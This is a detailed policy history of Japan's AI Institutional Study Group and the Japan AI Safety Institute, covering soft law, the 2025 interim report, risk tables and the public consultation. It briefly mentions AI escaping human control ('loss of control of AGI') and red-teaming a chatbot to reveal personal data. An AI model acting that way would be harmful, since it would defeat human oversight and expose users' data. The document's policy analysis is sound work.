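# AI safety risks and the Japan AI Safety Institute in the work of Japan's AI Institutional Study Group

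## The AI Safety Institute and the government's first proposals, 2023 to July 2024

Japan's AI Institutional Study Group (AI制度研究会, the "study group") was an expert panel that the government created in July 2024 to consider whether the country needed AI legislation. It sat under the AI Strategic Council, the government's senior advisory body on AI. Yutaka Matsuo, a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo, chaired both. In February 2025 the two bodies issued a joint interim report, *中間とりまとめ* (AI Strategic Council, 2025), which the government used as the basis for drafting the AI Promotion Act of 2025.

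The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) was founded five months before the study group. It studies methods and standards for evaluating the safety of AI systems and has no regulatory power. From the beginning, the debate on legislation included how much more the institute should do.

### Guidelines in place of a law

In early 2024 Japan had no statute aimed at large or high-risk AI models. General laws, such as the Penal Code and the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, applied whether or not AI was involved. Sector laws covered some products. A manufacturer needed the health minister's approval to sell a high-risk medical device, with or without AI, and a self-driving car had to meet safety standards under the Road Transport Vehicle Act. In May 2024 parliament passed a law that obliges large online platforms to handle removal requests faster and disclose how they do so.

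For everything else, the government relied on soft law, meaning non-binding guidance. In a July 2024 talk, Kenji Hiramoto, J-AISI's deputy director, explained that officials can write and change guidelines quickly but cannot compel anyone to follow them, while hard law, such as a statute, is binding but takes a long time to make (Hiramoto (2024), in *AI 規制について*). Under co-regulation, which combines the two, the law sets the basic duties, and public and private bodies work out the detailed rules together. In European product law, for example, statutes state general requirements and technical standards give manufacturers a way to meet them.

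*「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (May 2024), which the study group later used as its starting point, gives the AI Strategy Team's reasons for preferring soft law. The team consisted of officials from several ministries under Hideki Murai, then deputy chief cabinet secretary. It wrote that Japan's workforce was shrinking and that the country hoped AI would make up some of the loss. It expected legislation to lag behind the technology and thought detailed rules of conduct might hold back innovation.

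Japan relied mainly on two sets of voluntary rules. One came from the Hiroshima AI Process, which Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched at the G7 summit in May 2023, when Japan held the presidency. By October the G7 had agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI, and in December its leaders endorsed a policy framework containing both. Japan then extended the process beyond the G7 through a "Friends Group", which 49 countries and regions had joined when Kishida announced it in May 2024.

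The other was domestic. On 19 April 2024 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the communications ministry published the AI Guidelines for Business, which merged three older guidelines, according to METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver 1.0 Compiled* (2024). The Guidelines address developers, who build AI models and systems; providers, who put them into products and services; and businesses that use them. They set common goals under ten headings, including safety, fairness, privacy and transparency, and let each business decide how to reach them. Companies working on advanced AI get additional guidance that follows the Hiroshima texts. The ministries planned to keep revising the Guidelines and had reached version 1.2 by March 2026.

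One weakness of the voluntary Guidelines was that they carried no penalties. According to the minutes of the study group's first meeting, the AI Strategic Council's *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回） 合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), a member who had presented the Guidelines to foreign companies said they changed the subject on learning this. The member believed that the major companies complied anyway, and wanted legislation kept to a minimum, but thought the state might need legal force to get information out of developers. The public was less satisfied with the existing rules. In a KPMG survey of 17 countries that the AI Strategic Council cited, only 13% of Japanese respondents thought current laws were enough to make AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country, and 77% wanted regulation.

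### An institute without regulatory powers

Kishida announced J-AISI in December 2023, a month after Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit and presented its own institute. Early plans were fairly ambitious, and Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024* listed accreditation of AI companies among the functions under consideration. When the institute opened on 14 February 2024, its provisional tasks did not include accreditation.

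A founding paper, the Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* (2024), sets out J-AISI's tasks. J-AISI was to survey safety standards, checking tools and techniques against disinformation. It was also to consider criteria, guidance and a test environment, study how evaluations might be carried out, and work with its foreign counterparts. None of these tasks required it to test a company's model. The same paper describes the British institute, which was to evaluate advanced systems itself, independently of commercial pressure, and to do basic research. Japan AISI's June 2024 overview, *AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024), ruled out basic research for J-AISI, stating that it "is not an R&D organization". The overview also limited J-AISI's role in certification to supporting others' deliberations.

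J-AISI had an elaborate structure for such a small body. Ten ministries and agencies backed it, including the National Security Secretariat, the police and the defence ministry, along with four public research institutes and the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body that investigates security problems in software. The IPA housed the secretariat, which had five teams. A liaison council run by the Cabinet Office set policy and expected to meet two or three times a year. A steering committee under J-AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, was to meet monthly.

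Hiramoto said J-AISI had 25 or 26 staff in July 2024, compared with about 60 at the EU's AI Office and 30 to 40 at other countries' institutes. He described it as a backstage organisation that gave technical support to the Cabinet Office and other government regulators but was not a regulator itself. At the time it was busiest exchanging views with foreign governments and large technology companies on how to make rules for AI safety. It had also begun to match the terms in the Guidelines for Business with those in the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, so that a company following one could understand the other.

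### The May 2024 paper

The AI Strategy Team had started its inquiry in November 2023, three months before J-AISI opened. Critics were arguing that self-regulation might not reduce the risks enough, and that fair competition might require some regulation. The inquiry largely excluded national security because the government was dealing with it separately.

The Team sorted the risks that might need special measures into six groups:

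- **Safety of products and services:** malfunctions in medical devices, vehicles or robots that injure people.
- **Human rights:** invasion of privacy through surveillance and profiling, defamation with generated images, and discrimination in hiring or in official decisions.
- **Security and crime:** use in weapons and terrorism, more and better cyberattacks and fraud, disinformation that threatens democracy, and leaks of company secrets.
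- **Property:** losses from investment scams that use AI-generated material, or from the unintended release of company data used in training.
- **Intellectual property:** generated content that resembles existing works.
- **Other risks:** loss of jobs, concentration of data and profits in a few developers, and the lack of good AI in less widely spoken languages.

The last group also included the possibility of AI escaping human control, which the Team mentioned in one sentence as a warning from some academics. Its case for regulating the most capable models was based instead on security risks, systemic risk (failures that spread from one system to others), and the difficulty of dealing with risks at every point where someone applies a general-purpose model once it is in wide use. The Team reasoned that if everyone in the country might become a user, making demands of the big developers and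 platforms was one effective approach.

To decide who should face what kind of rule, the Team divided AI businesses by their role and by the level of risk.

| | High impact or high risk | Low impact or low risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers** | Consider whether a law should supplement the Guidelines | Avoid regulation, as many are start-ups or researchers; rely on the Guidelines |
| **Providers and users** | Apply existing sector laws; where there are none, build up specific requirements and use the Guidelines meanwhile | Rely on the Guidelines; encourage published governance policies and third-party certification |

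It added separate tasks for the government: to buy and use AI properly itself, and to collect information about AI that people were using to violate rights or break the law.

The Team suggested a new kind of law only in the top left cell. Developers of high-impact models might have to set up internal risk management, assess and reduce risks, and pass information to businesses that relied on their models. The Team took the content of these duties from the Hiroshima AI Process and the precedent for them from the EU and the United States. The EU was about to impose extra duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, with a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations used in training. The United States, under a 2023 presidential order, required reports from developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup>. The EU rules focused on rights and discrimination and the American ones on national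 security, but both governments had decided to impose legal duties on developers of large models.

The Team did not propose a threshold for Japan. It preferred to consider a model's size together with its use, because future models might perform well without being large. Any law would have to cover foreign companies serving Japanese customers, and might need to allow action against the supply or use of a model whose developer ignored the rules.

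It also set out the arguments for and against regulation. Regulation could make people more confident about using AI and so spread its use. But it would also cost companies money, might make them too cautious, and would be difficult to enforce online against developers who refused to comply. The Team favoured using soft law as far as possible and considering what hard law was necessary for high-risk uses and for AI that could lead to crime or violations of rights. It left almost everything else for further study.

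The paper was even more cautious about rules for providers and users. Operators of critical infrastructure used AI to diagnose wear in equipment or help with inspections, but people still made the decisions, so no ministry was planning to change its rules. The same was true of recruitment, where some employers screened video interviews with AI but had a person check every rejection. The Team thought the position would change once AI replaced human judgement instead of informing it, and the Cabinet Office said it would survey the use of AI in infrastructure. To counter deepfakes and other false content, the paper listed technical options (watermarks, records of a file's origin, labels applied by platforms) and raised the possibility of requiring deepfakes to be disclosed, as in the EU's draft law.

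### Three ideas for J-AISI

The AI Strategy Team discussed the new institute at three points in the paper, each time giving it a larger role than its founding tasks did.

If Japan regulated developers of high-impact models, a statute could fix the basic requirements on risk management and disclosure, and "AISI or another expert body" could work with industry to set out the details in guidelines and standards. The advantage of this co-regulation is speed, because an expert body can revise a standard without waiting for parliament. The institute would remain formally outside enforcement, but companies would have to take its documents much more seriously than voluntary guidance.

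The Team also wanted the government to consider giving J-AISI a mechanism for investigating AI safety problems, similar to the IPA's for software security, along with any institutional measures it would need, including legislation. Under the law on the promotion of information processing, the IPA examines security problems in software and, where necessary, publishes the steps that companies or users should take. The Team raised the idea when discussing AI that people were likely to misuse for fraud or disinformation. It thought the government or related bodies should look into actual or probable harm, publish the results and warn the public. Some people had asked for more, including orders to improve a system and the public naming of companies. The IPA model does not go that far, so it suited an institute that was not a regulator. It would still have been a large change for J-AISI, whose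 25 staff had until then mostly compared documents.

The third idea was a defence against regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it supervises. The Team thought this risk was especially high in AI, because officials who cannot see inside a system must rely on the people who built it. It proposed gathering specialists in a joint public-private body such as J-AISI, which could evaluate AI for safety and reliability whether or not Japan passed a law. J-AISI would also work with the British and American institutes to agree on standard safety measures and press developers and providers to adopt them.

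Pooling experts protects a government from dependence only if enough of them answer to the government, but the Team expected enforcement to draw on the expertise of private companies and wanted industry to take part when J-AISI wrote the detailed rules. J-AISI itself took staff on secondment from companies, and Murakami remained chief data officer of the insurer Sompo Japan while directing it. A member of the AI Strategic Council made a similar point when the council discussed the paper on 22 May 2024. According to the council's *第9回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024), the member said that the state would need more policy expertise of its own to avoid capture, and that much would depend on how it brought specialists into J-AISI and other public bodies.

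In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (February 2025), Japan AISI reported a staff shortage. It had about 30 staff, including part-timers, and attributed the shortage partly to restrictions tied to civil service terms of employment. It also found its many-layered structure slow, with participating agencies following different rules for handling information.

### The study group takes over

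The council's members supported the paper in May, though one said people were arguing about different things because nobody had settled what "high risk" meant or which regulation would suit it. In its innovation strategy of 4 June, the cabinet called for further work on the question, and on 19 July 2024 the council approved the study group by circulating the papers instead of meeting.

Under the terms of reference in the AI Strategic Council's *「ＡＩ制度研究会」の設置について（案）* (2024), the group was to examine what institutional arrangements Japan should have for AI, taking the May 2024 paper into account. Its meetings were normally closed. The chair would publish minutes or another account of them, but could withhold parts. The Cabinet Office acted as secretariat.

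The study group had fourteen members. They included Matsuo, law professors, practising lawyers, a researcher from Fujitsu, the chief cybersecurity strategist of the telecoms company NTT, and representatives of the software industry, the Japan Deep Learning Association and the business federation Keidanren. The group also included Yuka Kakinuma, from an association of consumer advisers, and Yuko Harayama, who headed the Tokyo centre of the Global Partnership on AI, an international body for responsible AI. Murakami, the head of J-AISI, was deputy chair, and the group would help to decide J-AISI's purpose.

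Kishida opened the substantive work on 2 August, at a joint meeting with the council, and gave the group four principles. The group should reconcile the response to risk with the promotion of innovation, building on existing guidelines and matching measures to the size of the risk. The system should be flexible enough to keep up with changes in technology and business. It should work with other countries' rules and conform to international guidelines. The government should also buy and use AI properly itself, because its practice would influence everyone else's. He left the group the question of whether any of this required a law.

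## How the study group treated the risks of AI, August 2024 to February 2025

The study group concluded that Japan needed a law on AI, but a light one. The law would support a government guideline for companies and let officials investigate serious incidents. The group proposed no penalties and expected existing laws to deal with almost everything else.

The study group reached this position in seven meetings, three of them hearings in August and September 2024. After the last hearing, it did not meet again until 26 December, when it discussed a draft report and approved it for publication. The approval came at a half-hour joint meeting with the council, attended by Shigeru Ishiba, Kishida's successor as prime minister.

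### The hearings

Nine of the fifteen witnesses were companies: Google, Microsoft, Meta, the telecoms company NTT, the Japanese AI firms Preferred Networks and ABEJA, the education company Benesse, Yamato Transport and Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation. The other six were two professors, a lawyer, the city of Kobe (which had passed its own AI ordinance that March), a network of AI research organisations and a Japanese committee on international AI standards.

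The group held short sessions, hearing four witnesses in 90 minutes on 10 September and six in 140 minutes two days later, according to its minutes for the third (2024) and fourth (2024) meetings. No organisation of artists, publishers or other rights holders testified, and members of the public later complained about their absence.

In slides for the hearing of 23 August, George Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, described an approach very close to the one the group adopted. He opposed relying on a single "AI law". He argued that people were not yet using AI widely enough to have found its problems, so a general statute would almost certainly regulate too much or too little. He preferred to imagine specific situations in which AI might do harm and divide responsibility among developers, providers and users. For particular uses of AI, he suggested that the government could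 revise the laws that already governed each sector.

### Existing law first

The main rule in the AI Strategic Council's interim report is that the government should respect companies' initiative and regulate by law only where it cannot expect voluntary efforts to work. Where a law already covers a field, officials should use that law first.

The group accepted that penalties make rules easier to enforce, but it shared the AI Strategy Team's worries about slow legislation and over-cautious companies. It thought that Japanese firms were unusually careful to obey the law and might respond to new rules by holding back research and services more than necessary. In the public consultation, JEITA, the electronics and IT industry association, objected that the behavior of Japanese companies was a poor basis for this argument because much of the generative AI used in Japan came from foreign companies.

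Like the Team, the group wanted any law to cover foreign companies too, and it suggested that officials approach them through their Japanese branches or representatives where they had any. It also wanted any regulation to be manageable for start-ups and neutral between technologies. It asked the government to consider how rules should apply to researchers who build a badly behaved AI to study safety.

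Applying the rule requires knowing when voluntary effort will fail, and the group gave no test for that. It said officials should analyse which kind of model causes a risk, which of the model's properties is responsible, and whom the risk affects. An association for the use of financial data asked the group to name the cases where it did not expect voluntary effort to be enough, but the final text includes none.

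### Fourteen risks and the laws that cover them

To show how much existing law already covered, the group matched examples of AI risks to the main statutes that applied.

| Risk | Example | Main existing laws |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks of secrets | Staff enter company secrets into an outside AI service | Unfair Competition Prevention Act, contract law |
| Copyright infringement | Training a model to imitate particular anime characters | Copyright Act |
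| Infringement of designs and trade marks | Generating a mark that resembles a registered one and using it on similar goods | Design Act, Trademark Act |
| Privacy violations | Training on personal data without consent | Constitution, Act on the Protection of Personal Information |
| Malfunctioning products | A self-driving car injures someone | Vehicle, medical product and product liability laws |
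| Deepfakes | Sexual images made without consent; phone fraud in a familiar voice | Penal Code, Civil Code, child pornography and online platform laws |
| Bias | Unsuitable AI decisions on hiring, dismissal or staff appraisal | Labour, privacy and anti-discrimination laws |
| Disinformation | False material about an election candidate | Election law, Penal Code, Civil Code, online platform law |
| Wrong official decisions | An AI error costs someone a public service | Constitution, Administrative Procedure Act |
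| Cyberattacks | Using generative AI to write a virus | Penal Code, unauthorised access law |
| Hallucination | An AI invents information and misleads a user | Civil Code |
| Environmental damage | Emissions from the electricity used in development | Global warming law |
| Harmful relationships with AI | Someone absorbed in conversations with an AI despairs and commits suicide | Basic Act on Suicide Prevention |
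| Loss of control of AGI | Humans can no longer control an AGI, and society falls into confusion | None |

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as a person.

The report's strongest evidence for relying on existing law is three criminal cases. In one, someone put celebrities' faces on the performers in sexual videos and published the results, an offence under defamation and copyright law. In another, someone used generative AI to write a computer virus, which the Penal Code prohibits. In the third, someone created a female character with generative AI and used her to cheat people out of money. In each case the law applied to the person who misused the tool. The cases provide little evidence about what the makers of such tools should do, or how many offenders the police never find.

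Existing laws fit other risks less closely. The group listed the platform law only for content that infringes someone's rights, so a fake that misleads the public without defaming anyone is harder to deal with. On privacy and copyright, the group relied on agencies that had already explained how their laws applied to AI. The privacy regulator had issued a warning about generative AI in June 2023, and a subcommittee of the Agency for Cultural Affairs had published its interpretation of the Copyright Act in March 2024.

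On bias, one member doubted that anyone was enforcing the law. At the December meeting, according to the council and study group's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), this member criticised AI that claims to read job applicants' emotions from their faces. The EU had largely banned this kind of AI in workplaces and schools. The member wanted ministries to check whether such uses complied with current law, enforce that law, and legislate if they found gaps. The final report asks the government to find out more about unsuitable AI screening of applicants.

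The group also advised the government to be careful about adopting AI output automatically where people's rights were at stake. It cited the US state of Michigan, where a system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud had a 93% error rate over two years and falsely accused 20,000 people.

The AI Strategic Council's December draft listed no law for two risks, loss of control of AGI and harmful relationships with AI. During the consultation, someone suggested the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention for harmful relationships, and the secretariat added it. This gave users no new protection, because the act is a framework for public prevention programmes and has no rules on chatbot design. The group proposed nothing specific for AGI.

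### Infrastructure, linked systems and national security

The group left medical devices, self-driving cars and infrastructure to the ministries that already supervised them, which were discussing with their industries whether AI required new measures. If current rules could not handle a new risk, the group said, the government should first clarify what the rules meant and then consider revising them or making new ones. It should also collect information on how operators were using AI in infrastructure, as the Cabinet Office had already said it would.

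Having each ministry supervise its own industry suits a faulty medical device better than systemic risk, because a ministry that supervises one industry may not see a failure coming from another. The group's example of systemic risk was a future in which many linked AI systems support society and behave unexpectedly, causing widespread disruption. It said only that the government should deal with this appropriately, and did not say who should watch the connections. The EU uses the same term mainly for dangers from the most capable general-purpose models, and one member of the public asked the group to make this difference clear. Meta wanted a definition based on scientific research, so that unfounded fears would not hold back development.

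The interim report gives the least space to the most serious threats. It says that people could use AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or to carry out cyberattacks. Its table of risks includes computer viruses but has no row for weapons. The group left it to the "relevant ministries" to consider further measures against these threats on national security grounds.

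### Doubts about computing thresholds

The group did not try to define which general-purpose models were dangerous enough to need special rules. The EU and American thresholds of 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> operations are convenient because developers can estimate the number before releasing a model. But the group shared the AI Strategy Team's doubts about relying on size, and observed that some models already performed well without being large. It said Japan needed to study what other factors to consider.

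On 20 January 2025, while the consultation was open, the new US administration revoked the order containing the American threshold. Microsoft pointed this out, and the group updated its text.

Companies disagreed about how to decide which models needed more oversight. According to the AI Strategic Council's summary of the consultation, Google agreed that risk did not depend on size. The software company Salesforce thought computing power was an important sign that a model might need more oversight, but not enough on its own. JEITA wanted Japan's approach to remain consistent with other countries', including on computing power. Meta complained that the group had not said which factors would decide whether a model was covered, and wanted the government to justify any that other countries did not use.

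The group had good reason to distrust a single number for identifying the most capable models, but it proposed no alternative. Without some way to identify those models, the government could not impose extra duties on their developers.

### A guideline and the power to ask questions

Besides a stronger central coordinating body, the group wanted a legal basis for two functions.

The first was a government guideline, based on the Hiroshima AI Process, that officials would encourage companies to follow voluntarily. The final report suggests that it might cover measures to reduce inappropriate output, disclosure of a system's risks, and suitable transparency about training data. Developers would share information with providers, and providers with users, because a system can change as it passes between them. For instance, further training by a provider may make the developer's risk assessment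 out of date. The group wanted to limit this sharing to what was really necessary, to protect trade secrets.

The second function was fact-finding. The government would monitor how companies developed and used AI, with particular attention to models that many people used every day. If AI used in Japan caused a serious problem, such as a violation of people's rights, or if officials detected that one was likely, the government would:

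1. investigate the cause;
2. give guidance and advice to those involved, where necessary;
3. tell the public what it had learned.

All of this depended on companies' help, so the group wanted a law under which the government could ask domestic and foreign companies for information. It proposed no penalties for refusing. The group thought that a law that only states companies' responsibilities still has some effect on their behaviour. It also warned officials not to use the new powers arbitrarily and asked them to respect due process and privacy.

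These proposals are much weaker than the legal duties that the AI Strategy Team suggested in May 2024 for developers of high-impact models. The study group put similar content into a voluntary guideline for AI in general. For developers who ignored the guideline, the group proposed only guidance and advice, and it dropped the Team's idea of acting against the model itself. However, the group was firmer on investigations than the Team, which had not decided whether investigations needed a law.

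According to the AI Strategic Council / AI Institutional Study Group's *Overviews of Interim Report*, the government should keep reviewing the legal system after taking these measures, to mitigate future risks.

### Two cases under the scheme

Suppose a fraudster uses AI to generate a video of a famous investor recommending a fake scheme, and advertises it on social media. The police can pursue the fraudster under the Penal Code. The investor can sue for the misuse of their image and ask the platform to remove the video. Under the guideline, officials would encourage the developer of the video tool to prevent such output, and perhaps to add watermarks that help people recognise AI-generated videos. If the harm was serious, the government could ask the developer how the fraud worked, advise it on prevention and warn the public.

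The scheme gives the authorities plenty to do about deepfake investment scams, but it works best if the police can identify the fraudster. If they cannot, much depends on the developer's goodwill. The member who raised these scams at the December meeting had asked for strict legal regulation of them.

Researchers might find that a foreign company's general-purpose model gives real help in making a biological weapon. If nobody had built the weapon, there might be no crime to prosecute, and no sector ministry would be clearly responsible. The government could still investigate, because the group's grounds for investigation included serious problems that were likely but had not yet happened. It could contact the company through its Japanese branch, ask for information and advise it to fix the model. The security ministries might take other measures, but the group did not describe any.

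If the company refused, the government could not use the scheme to force it to cooperate or to withdraw the model. The company would also have had no legal duty to test the model for this danger before releasing it. This case is much less likely than investment fraud but could do far more damage, and here the scheme depends even more on the company's cooperation.

### The public consultation

The government invited comments on the draft from 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025. It received 4,557 comments, 4,217 from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 organisations. Because the commenters chose to take part, the totals are better evidence of strong interest than of overall public opinion.

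Many individuals thought existing laws and guidelines were inadequate and wanted regulation with penalties. They asked for compulsory watermarks to counter defamatory deepfakes and child pornography, labels on AI-generated material, and disclosure of training data. Almost a quarter of their comments were about the passage on choosing between law and soft law.

The companies mostly supported the draft, but many wanted investigations kept narrow. The software company Yayoi wanted any compulsory powers limited to cases that gravely affected people's lives, safety, property or other rights. The Business Software Alliance feared that incident reports might help attackers. Salesforce said that when several companies have developed, adapted and deployed a system, none of them may have all the information needed to explain a failure. Microsoft wanted any reporting duty to cover only confirmed incidents,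 not potential ones or near misses. Under a similar limit, the weapons case could not be investigated until someone had been harmed. The group's proposal continued to cover likely problems.

Rights holders' organisations often sided with the individuals in wanting more regulation. The newspaper publishers' association asked for a duty to disclose training data, and the recording industry's association wanted mandatory labels and disclosure of who had made a deepfake. An association of anime and film workers wanted compulsory watermarks.

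JEITA agreed that existing law should come first, and proposed that any new law therefore concentrate on harmful relationships with AI and loss of control of AGI, the risks for which the draft had listed no law. This follows naturally from the group's own reasoning, since a new law adds most where there is none already. The secretariat only noted the comment, as it did with most others.

The consultation led to some changes. In reply to demands for penalties, the secretariat added the three criminal cases as evidence that the law already dealt with misuse. It also added examples of what the guideline might contain and noted that some countries required labels on AI services or content. But it did not recommend such labels for Japan, and the final report proposes no new penalties, computing threshold or legal duties for developers of the most capable models.

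The secretariat told the group and the council at their joint meeting on 4 February 2025 that the changes did not alter the substance, according to the *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025). One member argued that the state's duty to protect people's lives, property and rights could sometimes outweigh short-term innovation. Another asked for stronger protection of consumers against discrimination, privacy violations and AI fraud. Nobody opposed the report, and the two bodies adopted it. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister responsible for science and technology policy, said the government aimed to submit a bill during the current session of parliament.

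## The role the study group gave the AI Safety Institute

The study group wanted J-AISI to keep gathering knowledge about AI safety, writing guidance on evaluation and working with foreign institutes, roughly as it already did. It also expected J-AISI to support the new central coordinating body. It proposed no legal powers for J-AISI and did not ask it to test companies' models. Companies would evaluate their own systems, and independent certification might follow later.

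### J-AISI in the interim report

The AI Strategic Council's interim report describes J-AISI's work in two short passages. One, in the part on international cooperation, describes J-AISI as a hub for knowledge of AI safety in Japan and abroad that builds networks with other organisations and writes guidance for safety evaluations. The group thought this work would help make Japanese and foreign rules compatible, which would let Japanese companies enter foreign markets more easily and give people in Japan access to AI services worldwide.

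In the other passage, at the end of the discussion of certification, the group expected J-AISI to "continue" (引き続き) to survey, analyse, organise and publish information together with ministries and other bodies, and to support whatever organisation became the central coordinating body. The group wanted a law to set out the coordinating body's powers, including the power to ask ministries for cooperation. It did not seek similar legal powers for J-AISI, so J-AISI's influence would depend on how far officials used its advice.

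According to the AI Strategic Council's summary of the consultation, Microsoft praised the draft for clearly defining the roles of J-AISI and the coordinating body. The division of work is clear in outline, but the report does not say when the coordinating body should consult J-AISI or what should happen if the two disagree.

According to the AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 minutes, METI said at the joint meeting on 26 December 2024 that it would help J-AISI become a hub for AI safety evaluation methods, and Prime Minister Ishiba promised support for developing standards and evaluation methods. Matsuo said J-AISI's study of ways to make AI safer was important alongside the legal measures. None of them proposed giving J-AISI powers over companies.

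### The three ideas of May 2024

In May 2024, the AI Strategy Team had suggested a larger role for J-AISI. The study group kept parts of each suggestion but left out the parts that would have given J-AISI authority.

| May 2024 paper | Interim report |
|---|---|
| J-AISI or another expert body helps write detailed standards under a law that sets developers' basic duties | The government prepares a voluntary guideline, and J-AISI writes guidance on evaluation |
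| J-AISI investigates AI safety problems, as the IPA does for software | The government investigates, and J-AISI provides surveys, analysis and information |
| J-AISI brings specialists together to evaluate AI, which makes officials less dependent on the companies they supervise | J-AISI collects and shares knowledge, and companies evaluate their own systems |

Without legal duties for developers, J-AISI had no statutory requirements to turn into detailed standards. The group did not say who would do the technical work in investigations. J-AISI might help examine a faulty model, but the report does not assign it that task. The report also does not mention regulatory capture, the danger that had led the Team to propose a joint body of experts. Cooperation with foreign institutes was the best-preserved part of the Team's plan.

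The group did not propose any requirement to submit general-purpose models to J-AISI or anyone else, or any state testing of these models before release.

The minutes of the third to seventh meetings record no reason for keeping J-AISI's role so limited. Murakami, J-AISI's director, attended all five meetings as deputy chair, but the minutes do not name who made each comment, so they do not show what Murakami wanted.

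Witnesses at the hearings disagreed about state oversight of the most capable models. According to the AI制度研究会 minutes, Microsoft proposed on 12 September 2024 that developers of very high-risk models should have to notify the government, and that companies supplying computing power should need licences. These companies can see when a customer's computing passes a threshold without looking inside the model, so they could check that the customer had notified the government.

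Two days earlier, Preferred Networks had argued that such rules would not work in Japan. It said that rules for frontier models were mainly about national security, and that it was unrealistic to expect foreign companies to give Japan security information, even if a law required it (AI制度研究会 minutes of the third meeting). The same objection would apply to compulsory testing by J-AISI. But a company that wanted to keep its Japanese customers would have some reason to comply. The interim report includes neither a duty to notify nor licences for computing providers.

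### J-AISI's first year of work

The study group was asking J-AISI to continue work that, up to February 2025, had mostly produced guidance, surveys and comparisons of documents.

In September 2024 J-AISI published two guides for companies that develop or provide AI systems. The Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety builds on the AI Guidelines for Business and explains the basic ideas behind a safety evaluation. J-AISI defines safety broadly, covering physical, psychological and economic harm as well as fairness, privacy, security and transparency. The guide also covers evaluating the quality of a system's data.

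The other guide explains what to consider in red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find weaknesses in its safeguards. A tester might, for example, try to trick a customer service chatbot into revealing personal data. AISI Japan's *AIの戦略を支えるAIセーフティ* (2024), a set of slides for a November symposium on AI quality, presents both guides to an industry audience.

The guides did not settle how to compare companies' red-teaming results. At the hearing on 10 September, a lawyer from ABEJA said that nobody can compare them because "safety" covers so much in generative AI and testing methods vary so widely. The lawyer saw no point in making companies disclose their results until the industry agreed on methods and test data. The lawyer added that OpenAI and other large companies had most of the know-how, and asked for standards that smaller firms could manage. A member of the group agreed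 that Japan should prepare standard test data. In its February 2025 status report, Japan AISI said it planned to make the guides more detailed by trying them out, and to study whether software could do some of the evaluation.

J-AISI's comparison of the AI Guidelines for Business with the NIST risk management framework was more immediately useful to companies. The work began in January 2024, before J-AISI opened, and J-AISI published results in April and September. It concluded that the two were interoperable. Other countries' guidelines and some international standards had already been compared with the NIST framework, so a Japanese company could use the framework to relate the Japanese guidelines to them. In July J-AISI also published a Japanese translation of the framework, after agreeing on its interpretation with the US government.

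This result does not mean that American authorities would accept a Japanese evaluation, or that Japanese authorities would accept an American one. It also provides no evidence about the safety of any particular model.

J-AISI's surveys are the clearest example of the support the group wanted for the coordinating body. With the IPA, J-AISI published studies of AI security threats in May 2024 and of AI's risks to elections that December. It also made proposals for the government's rules on buying and using AI, and joined the secretariat that updates the AI Guidelines for Business. There it could influence the detailed rules for companies, as the AI Strategy Team had wanted, although the rules remained voluntary.

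### The international network and joint tests

In November 2024 J-AISI attended the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The network's members were the European Commission and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Singapore and Kenya. They adopted a mission statement and discussed the risks of AI-generated content, joint testing of foundation models (large models that developers adapt for many uses), and risk assessment for advanced AI. Japan and Singapore led the session on evaluating models in several languages.

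*AISI国際ネットワークにおける共同テスト演習について* (築地, 柏田 and colleagues, 2025) describes joint testing exercises with a multilingual part and a cybersecurity part. Japan had an obvious interest in multilingual testing because a model's safeguards may work less well in Japanese than in English. Joint tests also let a small institute share the work and learn how others evaluate models. The team came from J-AISI, the IPA, the University of Tokyo, the National Institute of Informatics and the company SherLOCK, among others, so J-AISI relied heavily on outside specialists.

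That November, Japan also took part in a red-teaming challenge in Singapore that tested large language models across languages and cultures. The National Institute of Informatics, the Japan Deep Learning Association and two universities joined in. J-AISI's February 2025 status report includes no findings from the challenge or from the network's joint tests.

These exercises show that J-AISI could take part in testing models despite its small staff. But they differ greatly from a system that requires developers to submit models before release, because the institutes needed no power over developers to arrange them.

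### Self-assessment now, certification perhaps later

The group distinguished between evaluating AI systems and evaluating how organisations manage AI. For systems, it said that developers, providers and users who understand the risks should generally assess and deal with those risks themselves. They could use evaluation software and teams of experts from inside or outside the organisation. J-AISI's guides support this approach by explaining to companies how to do the work.

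Self-assessment is less helpful to customers who cannot judge the results. The group thought third-party certification might help these customers if someone developed a useful scheme. A small business choosing a chatbot, for instance, could look for a certificate instead of examining the model. The group also suggested incentives for companies that obtained certificates, hoping that greater public confidence would enlarge the market.

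Organisations could likewise check their own management of AI or have an outside body certify it. The group thought a certification scheme would work better if it had different levels for different users and purposes and a way to accredit the certifiers. It also thought any scheme should build on the work of J-AISI and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The group left open who should take part and what criteria they should use.

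International standards for how organisations manage AI were further along than those for AI systems. In December 2023 ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for managing AI. They were also preparing ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against 42001. At the hearing on 10 September 2024, Hiroki Takamura, from the Japanese committee on AI standards, said 42006 was expected by the end of the year, which would allow international certification to begin. In February 2025 J-AISI reported that 42006 was still in development. Japan would also need its own accreditation and certification bodies.

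An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would show that a company has a sound process for managing AI, but not that a particular model refuses to help with a cyberattack. For products, ISO and IEC had only decided to develop a general framework, and were considering "joint certification", which would check both an organisation and its product or service. J-AISI discussed how Japan should respond.

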